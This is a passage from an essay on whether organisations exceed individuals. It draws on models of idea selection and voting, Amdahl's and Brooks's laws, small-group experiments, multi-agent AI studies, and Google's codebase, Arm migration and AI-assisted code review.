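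Imperfect judgement can enter the same formula. Let r be the correlation between the judges' ratings and the real differences in quality between ideas. If the company picks the idea with the highest rating, its expected quality is

100 + 20 · r · √(1 − ρ) · m(n)

Perfect judges have an r of 1. If r is 0, the company's choice is no better than random, and a thousand suggestions are no more useful than one. With r and ρ both at 0.5, the idea chosen from a thousand people's suggestions scores about 123, which five people with independent ideas and perfect judgement would match.

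Finding the very best idea is harder still. Gwern calculates that two measures must correlate at about 0.78 for the top item of ten on one measure to have an even chance of being the top item on the other. With 190 items, the correlation must be about 0.92. But a company seldom needs the very best idea. Gwern also points out that the expected quality of the chosen item keeps rising with the number of candidates, even as the chance of picking the best one falls.

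Organisation can make judgement worse. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* quotes Terwiesch, a brainstorming researcher, as saying that people in a group "are more likely to want to second the boss". If everyone defers, the company gets only the boss's judgement, however many people attend the meeting.

Miles's example of the recognition limit is move 37, AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol. In the model, r may be high for ordinary moves but zero or negative for moves like this one, which strong players have learned to avoid. Adding players would make it more likely that somebody suggests move 37 without making the group more likely to play it.

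### Averaging and voting

A group can also combine everyone's answers instead of choosing one person's. Suppose that a hundred engineers estimate the cost of a bridge, with a typical error of £20 million each. Some guess too high and others too low, so many of their errors cancel when somebody takes the average. For n people whose errors have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

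σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors are independent, a hundred engineers reduce the typical error from £20 million to £2 million. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because everybody relied on the same out-of-date price for steel, the typical error is still about £10 million. Adding more engineers hardly helps, because the typical error can't fall below σ√ρ, which is £10 million here, the same as for four engineers with independent errors.

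Voting does something similar for questions with two possible answers. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the first theorem about when a majority will be right. If an odd number n of people vote independently, and each is right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of people who vote correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose those k people from the group. If p is above one half, P(n) rises towards 1 as the group grows. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority 65% of the time, and 101 such voters do so about 98% of the time. About forty such voters would match an expert who is right 90% of the time.

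Condorcet's jury theorem shows that combining people can add more than quantity, because voters who are each barely better than a coin toss can together be more accurate than most experts. The effect reverses when each voter is right less than half the time. If 101 voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is correct only about 2% of the time.

The independence assumption is also unrealistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret ballots prevent people from influencing one another's votes but don't make the votes independent. Voters may have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same noisy room, and anything that misleads one of them will probably mislead others.

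For example, suppose the shared evidence is helpful in three quarters of cases, where each voter is right 70% of the time, and misleading in the rest, where each voter is right 30% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, since 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. But the majority of 101 voters is almost always right when the evidence is helpful and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 75% of the time rather than 98%. Adding voters would not raise this figure. In the theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as preferable to Condorcet's, a very large group's accuracy approaches the probability that the facts available to it support the right answer, plus half the probability that they support neither answer.

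If ten thousand analysts at a large bank all use the same wrong model of the housing market, they will all make the same mistake, and their agreement may make the bank more confident than a single analyst would be.

When people share what they know before a vote, each becomes better informed, but their votes also become more alike. Discussion helps most when they start out with different evidence, and can't help much if they have all read the same report.

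Adding weaker voters can also make a group's decisions less accurate. If one expert is right 90% of the time and two colleagues are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time. A company that knows who the expert is would do better to let the expert decide. If it doesn't know, counting everyone's vote may be safer than picking someone by job title.

### Dividing the work

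The models so far concern how good a group's answers are. Dividing up a job mainly affects how soon it finishes. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer brings limited benefits, because part of a program usually has to run in sequence. The same reasoning applies to people. If a share p of a job is parallel and the rest is serial, N workers will finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

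S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose a job takes one worker one unit of time, and a share p of it can be divided evenly among N workers. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before, so the whole job takes (1 − p) + p/N. If 95% of the job can be divided, 100 workers will finish it about 17 times as fast as one worker, and 25,000 workers will finish it about 20 times as fast. The limit is 20 times, however many people are available, because the other 5% still takes one twentieth of the original time.

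By Amdahl's formula, a company with 25,000 workers would gain much more from reorganising the job than from hiring. Cutting the serial share from 5% to 2.5% would let it finish about 40 times as fast as one worker, whereas doubling its workforce would make almost no difference. With the serial share at 5%, one person who worked 20 times as fast as everyone else would keep up with all 25,000 workers.

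Amdahl's law applies to finishing one job sooner. A company with many separate jobs can gain much more from adding people. AI Impacts notes that ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one therapist can. No patient's treatment gets any shorter, so the gain is in throughput, not latency.

The formula assumes that working together costs nothing. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why this is wrong for software. If everyone on a project has to coordinate with everyone else, n people have

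n(n − 1)/2

pairs to keep in touch. Five people have 10 pairs, fifty people have 1,225, and 25,000 people have more than 312 million. New arrivals also need training from colleagues who would otherwise be working. Brooks summed this up in what people now call Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly these costs can cancel the gains from dividing the work. Take a job of 1,000 working days, of which 50 are serial, and suppose that every pair of workers must spend a tenth of a day talking. With n workers, the job takes

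50 + 950/n + 0.1(n − 1) days

About 98 workers would finish fastest, in 69 days. A thousand workers would need 151 days, and 25,000 would need 2,550 days, about two and a half times as long as one person would need alone.

Companies can avoid this by organizing people in a hierarchy. If each person reports to one manager, 25,000 people have only 24,999 direct reporting links between them. But information then has further to travel. If each manager has ten subordinates, a message between two junior employees may have to pass along ten links, and someone may delay or distort it at each one. Companies can also divide the work so that most employees never need to talk to one another. Brooks's count therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on a company's size, but it shows that a company can benefit from more people only if it limits how much they have to coordinate.

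### Predictions for volume, breadth, speed and quality

The models make very different predictions about what a company gains by growing from 100 people to 10,000, even if the extra coordination takes no time or money.

| What the company gains | 100 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Volume: separate jobs done in a given time, relative to one person | 100 | 10,000 |
| Breadth: most fields it can cover with a full-time specialist in each | 100 | 10,000 |
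| Speed: how much faster than one person it finishes a job that is 95% parallel | 17 times | 20 times |
| Quality of the chosen idea, if ideas are independent and judges perfect | 150 | 177 |
| Quality of the chosen idea, if r and ρ are both 0.5 | 118 | 127 |
| Accuracy of a majority vote, if shared evidence misleads in a quarter of cases | 75% | 75% |

Volume and breadth can grow a hundredfold, though breadth stops growing once the company has a specialist in every field it needs. Speed on a single job barely changes, because a hundred people already achieve most of the possible speedup. Quality rises above that of an average individual, so the component objector is wrong to say that combining people adds only quantity. But it rises slowly, and is limited by how much the members differ and how well their judges recognize good ideas. With r and ρ both at 0.5, one person whose ideas were typically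 27 points better than average would match all ten thousand.

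## Controlled experiments on groups and individuals

The models leave out much of what happens when people work together, such as how they interrupt one another and sometimes stop trying. So psychologists have also tested groups directly since at least the 1930s, usually by giving the same problem to small groups and to people working alone. The results depend heavily on whom the group is compared with.

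### Compared with the average individual

In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to students in a social psychology class, half of whom worked alone and half in groups of four. Two of the puzzles involved ferrying people across a river in a small boat. In one, jealous husbands would not leave their wives with other men, and in the other, cannibals could never outnumber missionaries. The third was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Lorge and Solomon (1955) reanalysed her results in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*. The last column below gives their estimate of how many groups would succeed if a group needed one member who could solve the whole puzzle alone.

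| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Estimate from individual ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands | 3 of 21 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

The groups solved 53% of the puzzles they attempted and the individuals 8%. Shaw thought that the groups did better because their members interacted. Lorge and Solomon noticed that two groups had solved all three puzzles and two had solved none, which suggested that it mattered more who was in each group. If a fraction p of students can solve a puzzle, a random group of four will include at least one of them with probability

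1 − (1 − p)^4

For the jealous husbands problem, p is 3/21, which gives 46%. The groups did better, but with only five groups the difference could easily be luck. The same is true of the Tower of Hanoi.

This explanation fails for the missionaries puzzle, because none of the 21 individuals solved it but three of the five groups did. Lorge and Solomon therefore suggest that the puzzles have two stages, which different members can solve. If 15% of students could manage both stages of the jealous husbands puzzle, 15% only the first and 15% only the second, about 61% of groups would succeed, including 13% in which no member could have solved the puzzle alone.

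Lorge and Solomon chose these percentages to fit the results, so the good fit is weak evidence. To fit the missionaries puzzle, they had to assume that 20% of students could solve it alone, in which case the chance of all 21 individuals failing would be below 1%. But Shaw's record of mistakes supports the general idea. On the jealous husbands puzzle, 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, and none of the groups did.

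Two people who would each fail at a puzzle alone can solve it by pooling the stages each can complete, although every step comes from one of them. This is a small-scale counterexample to the objection that a group cannot be more capable than its members because every part is human.

Such results can occur even if people don't think better in groups. Ronald Hoppe tested groups of two and three and found that Lorge and Solomon's model explained their advantage without assuming any further benefit from working together. The model slightly overestimated the performance of the groups of three, perhaps because their members interfered with one another.

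In 1952 Donald Taylor and William Faust reported an experiment in which 105 students played Twenty Questions alone, in pairs or in fours. The groups found the answers sooner and with fewer questions, but they used more working time in total because two or four people worked on each problem. A company might accept the extra labour to solve one urgent problem. If it had a hundred separate problems, it would get through them faster by giving each to one person.

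### Compared with the best individual

A group that beats its average member may just contain one good solver. To rule this out, *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Patrick Laughlin and colleagues, 2006) compared groups with the best of an equal number of people working alone. The 760 students had to break a code in which ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9. On each trial, they proposed a sum in letters, received the answer in letters, then made a guess about the code and learned whether it was right.

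A well-chosen sum can save several trials. The ten digits add up to 45, for example, so if someone adds all ten letters, the two letters in the answer must stand for 4 and 5.

Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals working alone, and they proposed more complex equations. Scientific American reports that pairs did only as well as two people working separately. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

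For this task, the objector is wrong that combining people adds only quantity. Three people working together did better than any of three people working apart, probably because someone with a good idea about a code can easily show the others why it works. The result is still modest, because the best of three to five students is not an outstanding code-breaker and adding people beyond three brought no further benefit.

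Science News' *Groups recall travel details better than loners* describes a memory experiment by the biologist Ralf Kurvers and colleagues in which people tried to reconstruct announcements from stations and airports. The groups exchanged opinions, went with the majority, and remembered the details better than their most accurate member could alone.

In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) tested whether a group's advantage depends on how complex the task is. Participants had to assign students to dormitory rooms while respecting various rules and preferences. They first worked alone so the researchers could measure each person's skill before forming teams, according to *Empirica*, which describes the software behind the experiment. Groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one when the task was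 complex, but not when it was simple.

Room assignments depend on one another, because a student who takes one room may force three others to move. This makes the task more like designing an aircraft than counting ballots, and groups did relatively better as it became more complex. But their advantage was in speed and efficiency, which does not show that they found better solutions than anyone else could. Almaatouq's advice to managers, as reported by MIT Sloan, is also about speed. A manager who wants a workable solution as soon as possible should give a complex problem to a group and a simple one to people working independently.

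### Process loss

Groups often do worse than their members' abilities would allow. Psychologists call this shortfall process loss. Ivan Steiner, who studied group productivity in the 1960s and 1970s, expressed the idea as a subtraction:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

*The Ringelmann effect*, a rope-pulling study from 1974, found that people pulled less hard in pairs and threes than alone, though adding a fourth, fifth or sixth person made little further difference. In a second experiment, participants pulled less hard even when they wrongly believed that others were pulling with them, so poor coordination could not explain their reduced effort.

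In experiments published in 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe found that people who brainstormed together produced fewer ideas than the same number of people who brainstormed apart and pooled their ideas afterwards. To find out why, they put people in separate rooms and made some of them wait to speak until nobody else was speaking. These people produced fewer than half as many ideas as those who could speak whenever they liked, even if they could not hear what the others said, so having to wait for a turn was enough to cause most of the loss.

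This reduces the number of ideas a company gets more than the quality of its best one. In the model where a company keeps the best of many independent ideas, cutting the number from 100 to 50 lowers the expected score of the best one from 150 to about 145. People can also easily avoid the loss by writing down their ideas before they meet.

Failing to share information is a more serious problem for a large corporation, whose main advantage is that different employees know different things. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the candidate with the most strengths. In other groups, each member knew only a few of that candidate's strengths, though the group together knew all of them. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose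 the best candidate.

The members could have solved the problem by telling one another everything they knew, but they mostly discussed what they all already knew, and their discussion tended to confirm their initial preferences. A corporation can have the same problem if an engineer, a lawyer and an accountant each know a different reason to cancel a project but all know the same three reasons to continue. They can make the wrong decision without anyone being lazy or dishonest. The models of specialisation leave this problem out because they assume that the group always knows which member to listen to.

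### A general factor of group performance

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists attribute this to general intelligence, or *g*, a single factor that statistically accounts for much of the variation in people's scores. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues claimed to have found a similar factor in groups. They gave 192 small groups a range of tasks, such as solving visual puzzles and planning a shopping trip. In each of their two studies, one factor accounted for over 40% of the variation in the groups' scores.

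In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) review the evidence for this factor, which its supporters call *c*. In Woolley's first study, *c* correlated at 0.52 with how well groups played draughts against a computer, and in the second it correlated at 0.28 with how well they did an architectural design task. The average intelligence of a group's members predicted these results less well. If this is right, a group can be generally clever without having especially clever members.

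Critics have disputed both parts of the claim. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed six samples and concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explained much of the variation across tasks. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three new studies with 106 groups and found a common factor, but attributed it mostly to the members' intelligence. In their data, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups.

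Rowe and colleagues found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers had partly or completely failed. Pooling eight samples, they found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on other tasks, so *c* accounts for about 7% of the variation in that performance. They also warned that most of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

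A larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The way a group worked together predicted its score best, followed by the members' individual skill and then the make-up of the group. But Woolley was a co-author, so the analysis is not the independent confirmation that Rowe and colleagues wanted. *High-performing teams*, a 2024 study, found no significant link between groups' scores and three things Woolley had proposed as causes: how evenly members took turns to speak, how well they read other people's emotions and how many of them were women.

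Even if the factor is real, it only compares groups with one another, so it can't show that groups exceed individuals. Suppose a researcher subtracted 20 points from every group's score on every task. The differences between groups would stay the same, and so would the correlations between tasks and the factor derived from them. Groups could therefore have a general factor even if every group did worse than its least able member working alone.

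A corporation that is good at many tasks might just have many good specialists, or it might be organised in a way that helps with almost everything it does. Riedl's finding about how groups work together favours the second possibility, at least for small groups. If the same were true of corporations, "intelligent" would be a more natural description of the whole organisation, but we still wouldn't know whether it was more intelligent than a person.

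### Compared with an individual who has AI

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, a large maker of consumer goods, that compared individuals and pairs working with and without AI. In 2024, 791 employees spent a day developing ideas for their own business units, such as new products or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned 154 people to work alone, 155 to work alone with an AI tool that used GPT-4, and the rest to work in pairs, with 115 pairs having no AI and 126 pairs having the tool. Each pair consisted of one commercial specialist and one person from research and development. Expert evaluators scored the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced.

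Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than individuals without AI. Compared with the same individuals, those working alone with AI scored 0.37 higher and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, and perhaps slightly better.

When individuals and pairs both had AI, pairs scored only 0.02 standard deviations higher on average. Pairs with AI may still have been more likely to produce the best proposals. About 15% of their proposals ranked in the top tenth of all proposals, compared with about 8% for individuals with AI, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061).

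Even without AI, the pairs gained little for the extra labour. If the company had asked two people to work separately and kept the better proposal, the model of the best idea predicts a gain of 0.56 standard deviations, more than twice what the pairs achieved. This assumes that their ideas were independent and that the company could tell which was better, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many pairs would have done better working separately.

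Pairs without AI were better than AI users at judging their own ideas. Each person or pair wrote down five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people and pairs with AI and 20% for a random choice. The AI users' ideas were better to begin with, which more than made up for their weaker choices.

AI also gave individuals some of the breadth that would otherwise require a colleague. Research staff working without it tended to make technical proposals and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference disappeared among those who used it. Some of the measured gain in quality may reflect presentation, since individuals with AI wrote proposals more than twice as long as those of individuals without it, and the detail may have impressed evaluators. Still, GPT-4 is now an old model, and the pairs would probably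 have a higher standard to beat in a similar experiment with current tools.

### Groups of AI agents

In experiments on people, a larger group usually does more thinking and is also organised differently, so it is hard to tell which caused an improvement. Researchers have more control over AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a series of actions. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with groups of up to four. They set the same limit on total reasoning steps for a group as for a single agent, so each member of a group had fewer steps.

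The experiments covered 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. In some groups the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In others they reported to a coordinator, discussed the problem as equals, or did some of both. The table gives average scores for four of the six kinds of task.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
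| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is largely a parallel task. One agent can read about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. Planning in Minecraft is a serial task, because each thing the player makes uses up materials, which changes what the player can make next. A single agent that had to build a wall looked up the recipe, laid out six blocks and made the wall. A group gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the building to a third, though only the third did anything useful. The agents then used much of their limited budget on messages to one another.

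The finance result is strong evidence against the idea that combining components can only add quantity. The agents in each group ran on language models from the same company, so the group did not benefit from a superior outside model, and it had no more reasoning steps than the single agent. Dividing the work made better use of those steps. The groups did use more resources overall, however, because coordination added 58% to 515%.

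Organising agents into groups often had no effect or did harm, and the average change in performance across all tasks and kinds of group was −0.3%. Kim and colleagues also found that groups rarely helped once a single agent scored above about 45%. This complicates the comparison between finance and Minecraft, because single agents already scored above that level in Minecraft and well below it in finance. But they also scored above it at fixing software, where the best groups did almost as well as single agents, so the serial nature of the Minecraft tasks probably caused much of the decline there. The software results come from only 20 problems for each combination, too few to say confidently whether groups were slightly worse or no different.

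*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examines larger groups of agents that develop web applications. The amount of text each agent processed fell as the group grew to about eight agents, then rose as coordination began to add more text than dividing the work saved. This resembles Fred Brooks's account of software teams, but the paper's result concerns the amount of text processed, not the quality of the work. The group size that minimizes this amount also depends on how the agents communicate, so eight is not a general limit.

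### From small groups to large firms

Most of the human groups in these experiments had two to six members, who worked together for a few hours or a day. A corporation may have 25,000 employees who work together for years, so it is hard to know how well the results apply to corporations.

Process loss could well be smaller in a firm. Students who have just met have no established division of labour and no record of what worked last time. A firm can learn from its mistakes, for instance by making people write down ideas before a meeting or by requiring a lawyer's report before a merger. It can also learn which tasks groups do badly and give those to individuals. Procter & Gamble's employees were experienced professionals working on real problems, but even they worked with a randomly chosen partner for only one day.

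Stasser and Titus's groups of four students failed to share what they knew, even though they sat together and had nothing to gain from keeping it secret. Large firms have the additional problem that managers who pass information along may have reasons to hide bad news.

Laughlin's groups gained nothing from a fourth or fifth member, so his result can't explain why a firm would employ 25,000 people. A firm that size has to divide a huge project into thousands of problems that small groups or individuals can solve, and then make the solutions fit together. Testing this directly would mean randomly assigning tens of thousands of equally able people either to a company or to an unorganised crowd, and comparing what each had produced years later.

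## The billion-line codebase

Nobody is likely to run that experiment, but companies' records of their work can partly replace it. Software companies keep especially detailed records, because a codebase's history normally shows who changed which lines.

Google's figure of two billion lines comes from Potvin and Levenberg (2016), in *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, which describes the repository that 95% of the company's developers shared. A repository holds the current version of every file and the history of earlier versions. These were its main statistics in January 2015, except that the last row is for 2014:

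| | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Lines of source code | 2 billion |
| Source files | 9 million |
| Developers | more than 25,000 |
| Commits (recorded changes) by people each workday | 16,000 |
| Commits by automated systems each workday | 24,000 |
| Lines changed each week | 15 million |

Google's developers changed fifteen million lines of code every week, about as many as there were in the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

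*Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's "multi-billion line codebase" but gives no exact count. The earlier figure of two billion lines is probably too low for today's codebase. It also never covered all of Google's software, since the Android and Chrome teams kept their code elsewhere.

Automated systems made 60% of the commits to Google's codebase in 2015. People had made most commits until 2012, and automation accounted for most of the growth after that. So, at least if machines count as part of the firm, the objection that every contributor is human described the codebase poorly even before AI could write programs. But people had written the automated systems and decided what they should do.

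### How one change gets in

Suppose a Google developer notices that a calendar shows the wrong date to people who cross time zones. Her fix goes through five stages in the process that Potvin and Levenberg describe.

1. She opens a workspace, a private view of the repository in which her edits appear on top of everyone else's current code. She can read almost all of the repository, but her workspace stores only the files she changes. An average workspace has fewer than ten.
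2. Automated systems test and analyse her change. They also rebuild the software that depends on the files she edited, which may include projects she has never heard of.
3. Another developer reviews the change and comments on its design, complexity, tests and style. She revises it until the reviewer marks it "Looks Good To Me".
4. An owner of the directory approves it. Every directory has owners, usually the developers who work on the project there, and they decide whether a change is appropriate for their part of the codebase.
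5. The system commits the change to the single current version that nearly everyone works from. Other developers can use the new code immediately. If it causes widespread failures, another system automatically undoes it.

No stage requires anyone to understand the whole codebase. The author has to understand a few files, the reviewer the change, and the owner one directory. The build system finds other software the change could affect by following recorded dependencies, so nobody has to remember them.

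Nobody could understand the whole codebase. A person who read one line a second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 278 years to read two billion lines once. In a forty-hour week, this reader would read 144,000 lines, about 1% as many as colleagues changed in the same week.

This is a real example of a product that no human can hold in mind, even though a human can understand each step. It also shows how a company can avoid most of the communication overhead described by Brooks's law. The engineer who fixed the calendar needs to talk to one or two people, not 25,000, because everyone else can see her change in the repository. Commits must enter in a single sequence, averaging about one every two seconds around the clock, but computers handle the sequencing.

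Problems build up in the codebase because nobody understands all of it. Potvin and Levenberg report that teams often don't think about how much other code their own depends on, so unnecessary dependencies accumulate. Developers sometimes waste time updating projects that their colleagues have abandoned. Each change can look sensible to its author, its reviewer and the directory's owner while the codebase as a whole gets worse. Google has built tools to find unused code and unnecessary dependencies, but people have to run them and deal with the results.

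### Changing thousands of projects at once

Directory owners make small changes safer, but they could make a very large change almost impossible. If a developer wants to replace an outdated function that thousands of projects use, thousands of owners may have to agree.

Google uses a tool called Rosie to make very large changes to its code. A developer first creates a single change, either by finding and replacing text across the repository or with a more sophisticated program. Rosie splits it along directory lines into smaller changes, tests each one separately and sends it to the appropriate reviewers. It then commits each piece that passes its tests and review. Developers usually introduce the new code first, in a way that lets the old code keep working, and remove the old code once nothing uses it.

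A modernisation of this kind can affect half a million places in the code, across hundreds of thousands of files. The developer who starts it understands the rule for making the change but has never seen most of the code it affects. The owners know their own code but may know little about why the rest of the company needs the change.

Rosie made it easy to propose thousands of automatically generated changes, but people still had to read them, and reviewing became a burden. In 2013 Google set up a committee to weigh the benefit of each large change against the time it would take reviewers, and the number of commits through Rosie fell the following year.

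A shared repository can improve the quality of software as well as its quantity. Google's compiler specialists, who maintain the tools that turn source code into working programs, used performance data from the entire codebase to choose better default settings. Potvin and Levenberg report that Java developers across Google saw a drop of more than half, from 2014 to 2015, in the processor time their programs spent on garbage collection, which reclaims memory a program no longer needs. A team working alone would have had neither the specialists nor the data. In this case organisation made each program better, though a human engineer could understand every new setting.

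### What the line count measures

If 25,000 developers share two billion lines equally, each has

2,000,000,000 / 25,000 = 80,000 lines

At 15 million changed lines a week, each developer changes

15,000,000 / 25,000 = 600 lines a week

One person working at that rate would need

2,000,000,000 / 600 ≈ 3.3 million weeks, or about 64,000 years

The estimate of 64,000 years is very rough. The 15 million lines exclude automated commits, generated files and open-source software that Google imported, but Potvin and Levenberg mention no such exclusions for the two billion. If some of the two billion came from those sources, a lone developer would have less to write, and the estimate is too high. But many changed lines replace existing ones, so someone who changes 600 lines a week adds fewer than 600, which makes the estimate too low. Even if it is a hundred times too high, the job would still take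 640 years.

The codebase is far larger than one person could write by hand. But 600 lines a week is only 120 each working day, which is not a superhuman pace, so someone who objects that every part of a corporation is human can accept every number above.

A line count also treats all lines as equally difficult and equally useful. A thousand lines copied from another file count the same as a thousand lines that took a year to get right. Deleting duplicate code often improves a codebase but reduces its line count. If another company provided the same services with one billion lines, half as many, we would probably think its engineers had done better.

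### The move to Arm processors

Google's move to a new kind of processor is unusually good evidence that line counts can mislead. Its servers had long used x86 processors, and the company wanted its software to run on Arm processors as well. The two follow different basic instructions, so programs built for one won't normally run on the other. Potvin and Levenberg had already mentioned an experiment to test whether Google's data centres could use processors other than x86.

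Engineers began with a few of the largest systems, meeting weekly and testing each system carefully. They expected a huge task, with endless trouble from the different instructions. Most of the problems were simple, such as settings that assumed an x86 processor or tests that required exactly the same decimal result as before. *At Google, the future is multiarch* (Ranganathan and Dobson, 2025) quotes an engineer who said that most of the difficulty was "configs and boring stuff".

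Google could not continue this way because it had more than 100,000 packages (ready-to-run bundles of programs and data). A one-hour meeting about each package would take one person about fifty working years. So engineers used Rosie to generate changes, many of which added a single line to a project's settings. Another system gradually moved programs to Arm machines, monitored them for crashes and slow performance, and moved them back if something went wrong.

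By October 2025 Google had ported about 30,000 packages. An update to Ranganathan and Dobson's post raises this to about 60,000, which account for around 75% of the work Google's server processors do. The update is dated December 2026, although a copy was apparently online by August.

Christopher and colleagues analysed 38,156 commits from the migration, which changed about 700,000 lines. They used an AI model to sort the commits into categories, so the numbers below are approximate.

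| Kind of change | Commits | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Settings for building, testing and releasing software | 32,204 | 139,611 |
| Reversing changes and removing old material | 940 | 163,042 |
| Building tools for the migration | 644 | 125,536 |
| Adapting program code to Arm | 378 | 25,392 |

Adapting program code, which people had expected to be the main job, made up 1% of the commits and less than 4% of the lines. Rosie generated 31,984 commits, 84% of the total, but most were tiny, so they contained only 14% of the lines.

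The largest commits were not the hardest. Christopher and colleagues call just 19 commits trivial, but those 19 contain 32% of all the changed lines. One of them deleted 57,000 lines by removing a tool that nobody needed any more. The 19 don't include every easy commit, since many of the one-line edits to settings were surely easy too.

At the other extreme, 12 commits dealt with the order in which processors read and write shared memory. Arm processors are less strict about this order than x86 processors, so a program with a hidden mistake can work for years on x86 and then fail unpredictably on Arm. These 12 commits changed 49 lines in total, while deleting the old tool changed more than a thousand times as many. Fixes of this kind were among the hardest for Google's AI repair tool, though it attempted very few of them.

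The migration was still impressive because Google found a way to change tens of thousands of packages without holding a conversation about each one. This depended partly on owners trusting the automation. Early on, they refused about 5% of the proposed moves, but this fell to 0.6% as their confidence grew. In the final phase, Google approved the changes centrally and no longer asked each owner. No single change required superhuman insight, and an engineer with the same authority and tools might have managed much of the migration with a small team.

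### What one engineer can do with AI

The 64,000-year estimate assumes that a person writes code by hand, but AI can write it much faster. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. His port of Bun to another programming language came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with AI writing the code and one engineer supervising. This is probably the half-million-line translation that Genewein and colleagues mention.

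That is about 48,700 lines a day, more than 500 times the average rate of a Google developer in 2014. At this pace, two billion lines would take about 112 years, longer than anyone's career, but a system four times as fast would need only 28. If the claim that no individual could produce such a codebase depends only on the number of lines, a moderate improvement in AI could make it false.

However, the comparison overstates what one engineer could do. A port starts from a finished design, whereas Google's developers also had to decide what to build, find out what users wanted and abandon some of their attempts. The estimate also assumes that one person can keep supervising work at this rate for a century, while the codebase grows to thousands of times the size of Bun.

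Google's own developers now have similar help. Singh's *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says* reports that Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generated about 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* gives earlier figures of 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. Pichai also said that engineers and AI agents had completed a complex migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) calls such claims about time "pretty impossible to fact-check".

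Even if the 75% figure is accurate, it doesn't mean that Google produces four times as much software, since AI may write code that people would otherwise have written. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written functions, which are small units of code, in more than 30 million commits on GitHub, a website where developers share their work. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. The summary in *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) puts the resulting increase in developers' output at only 3.6%. These developers were working earlier than those Pichai described, and with weaker tools, so the gap between AI's share of the code and its effect on output may have narrowed since.

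AI-written code also affects the strong form of the component objection, which depends on people being able to understand every step. If AI writes most of the steps, people may understand them only by reviewing them, so it matters how careful the review is.

### The review bottleneck

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change that a developer submits for approval, and merging it adds it to the main codebase. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged.

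The company reached its target in the tenth month, but review did not keep up. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
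| Pull requests that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

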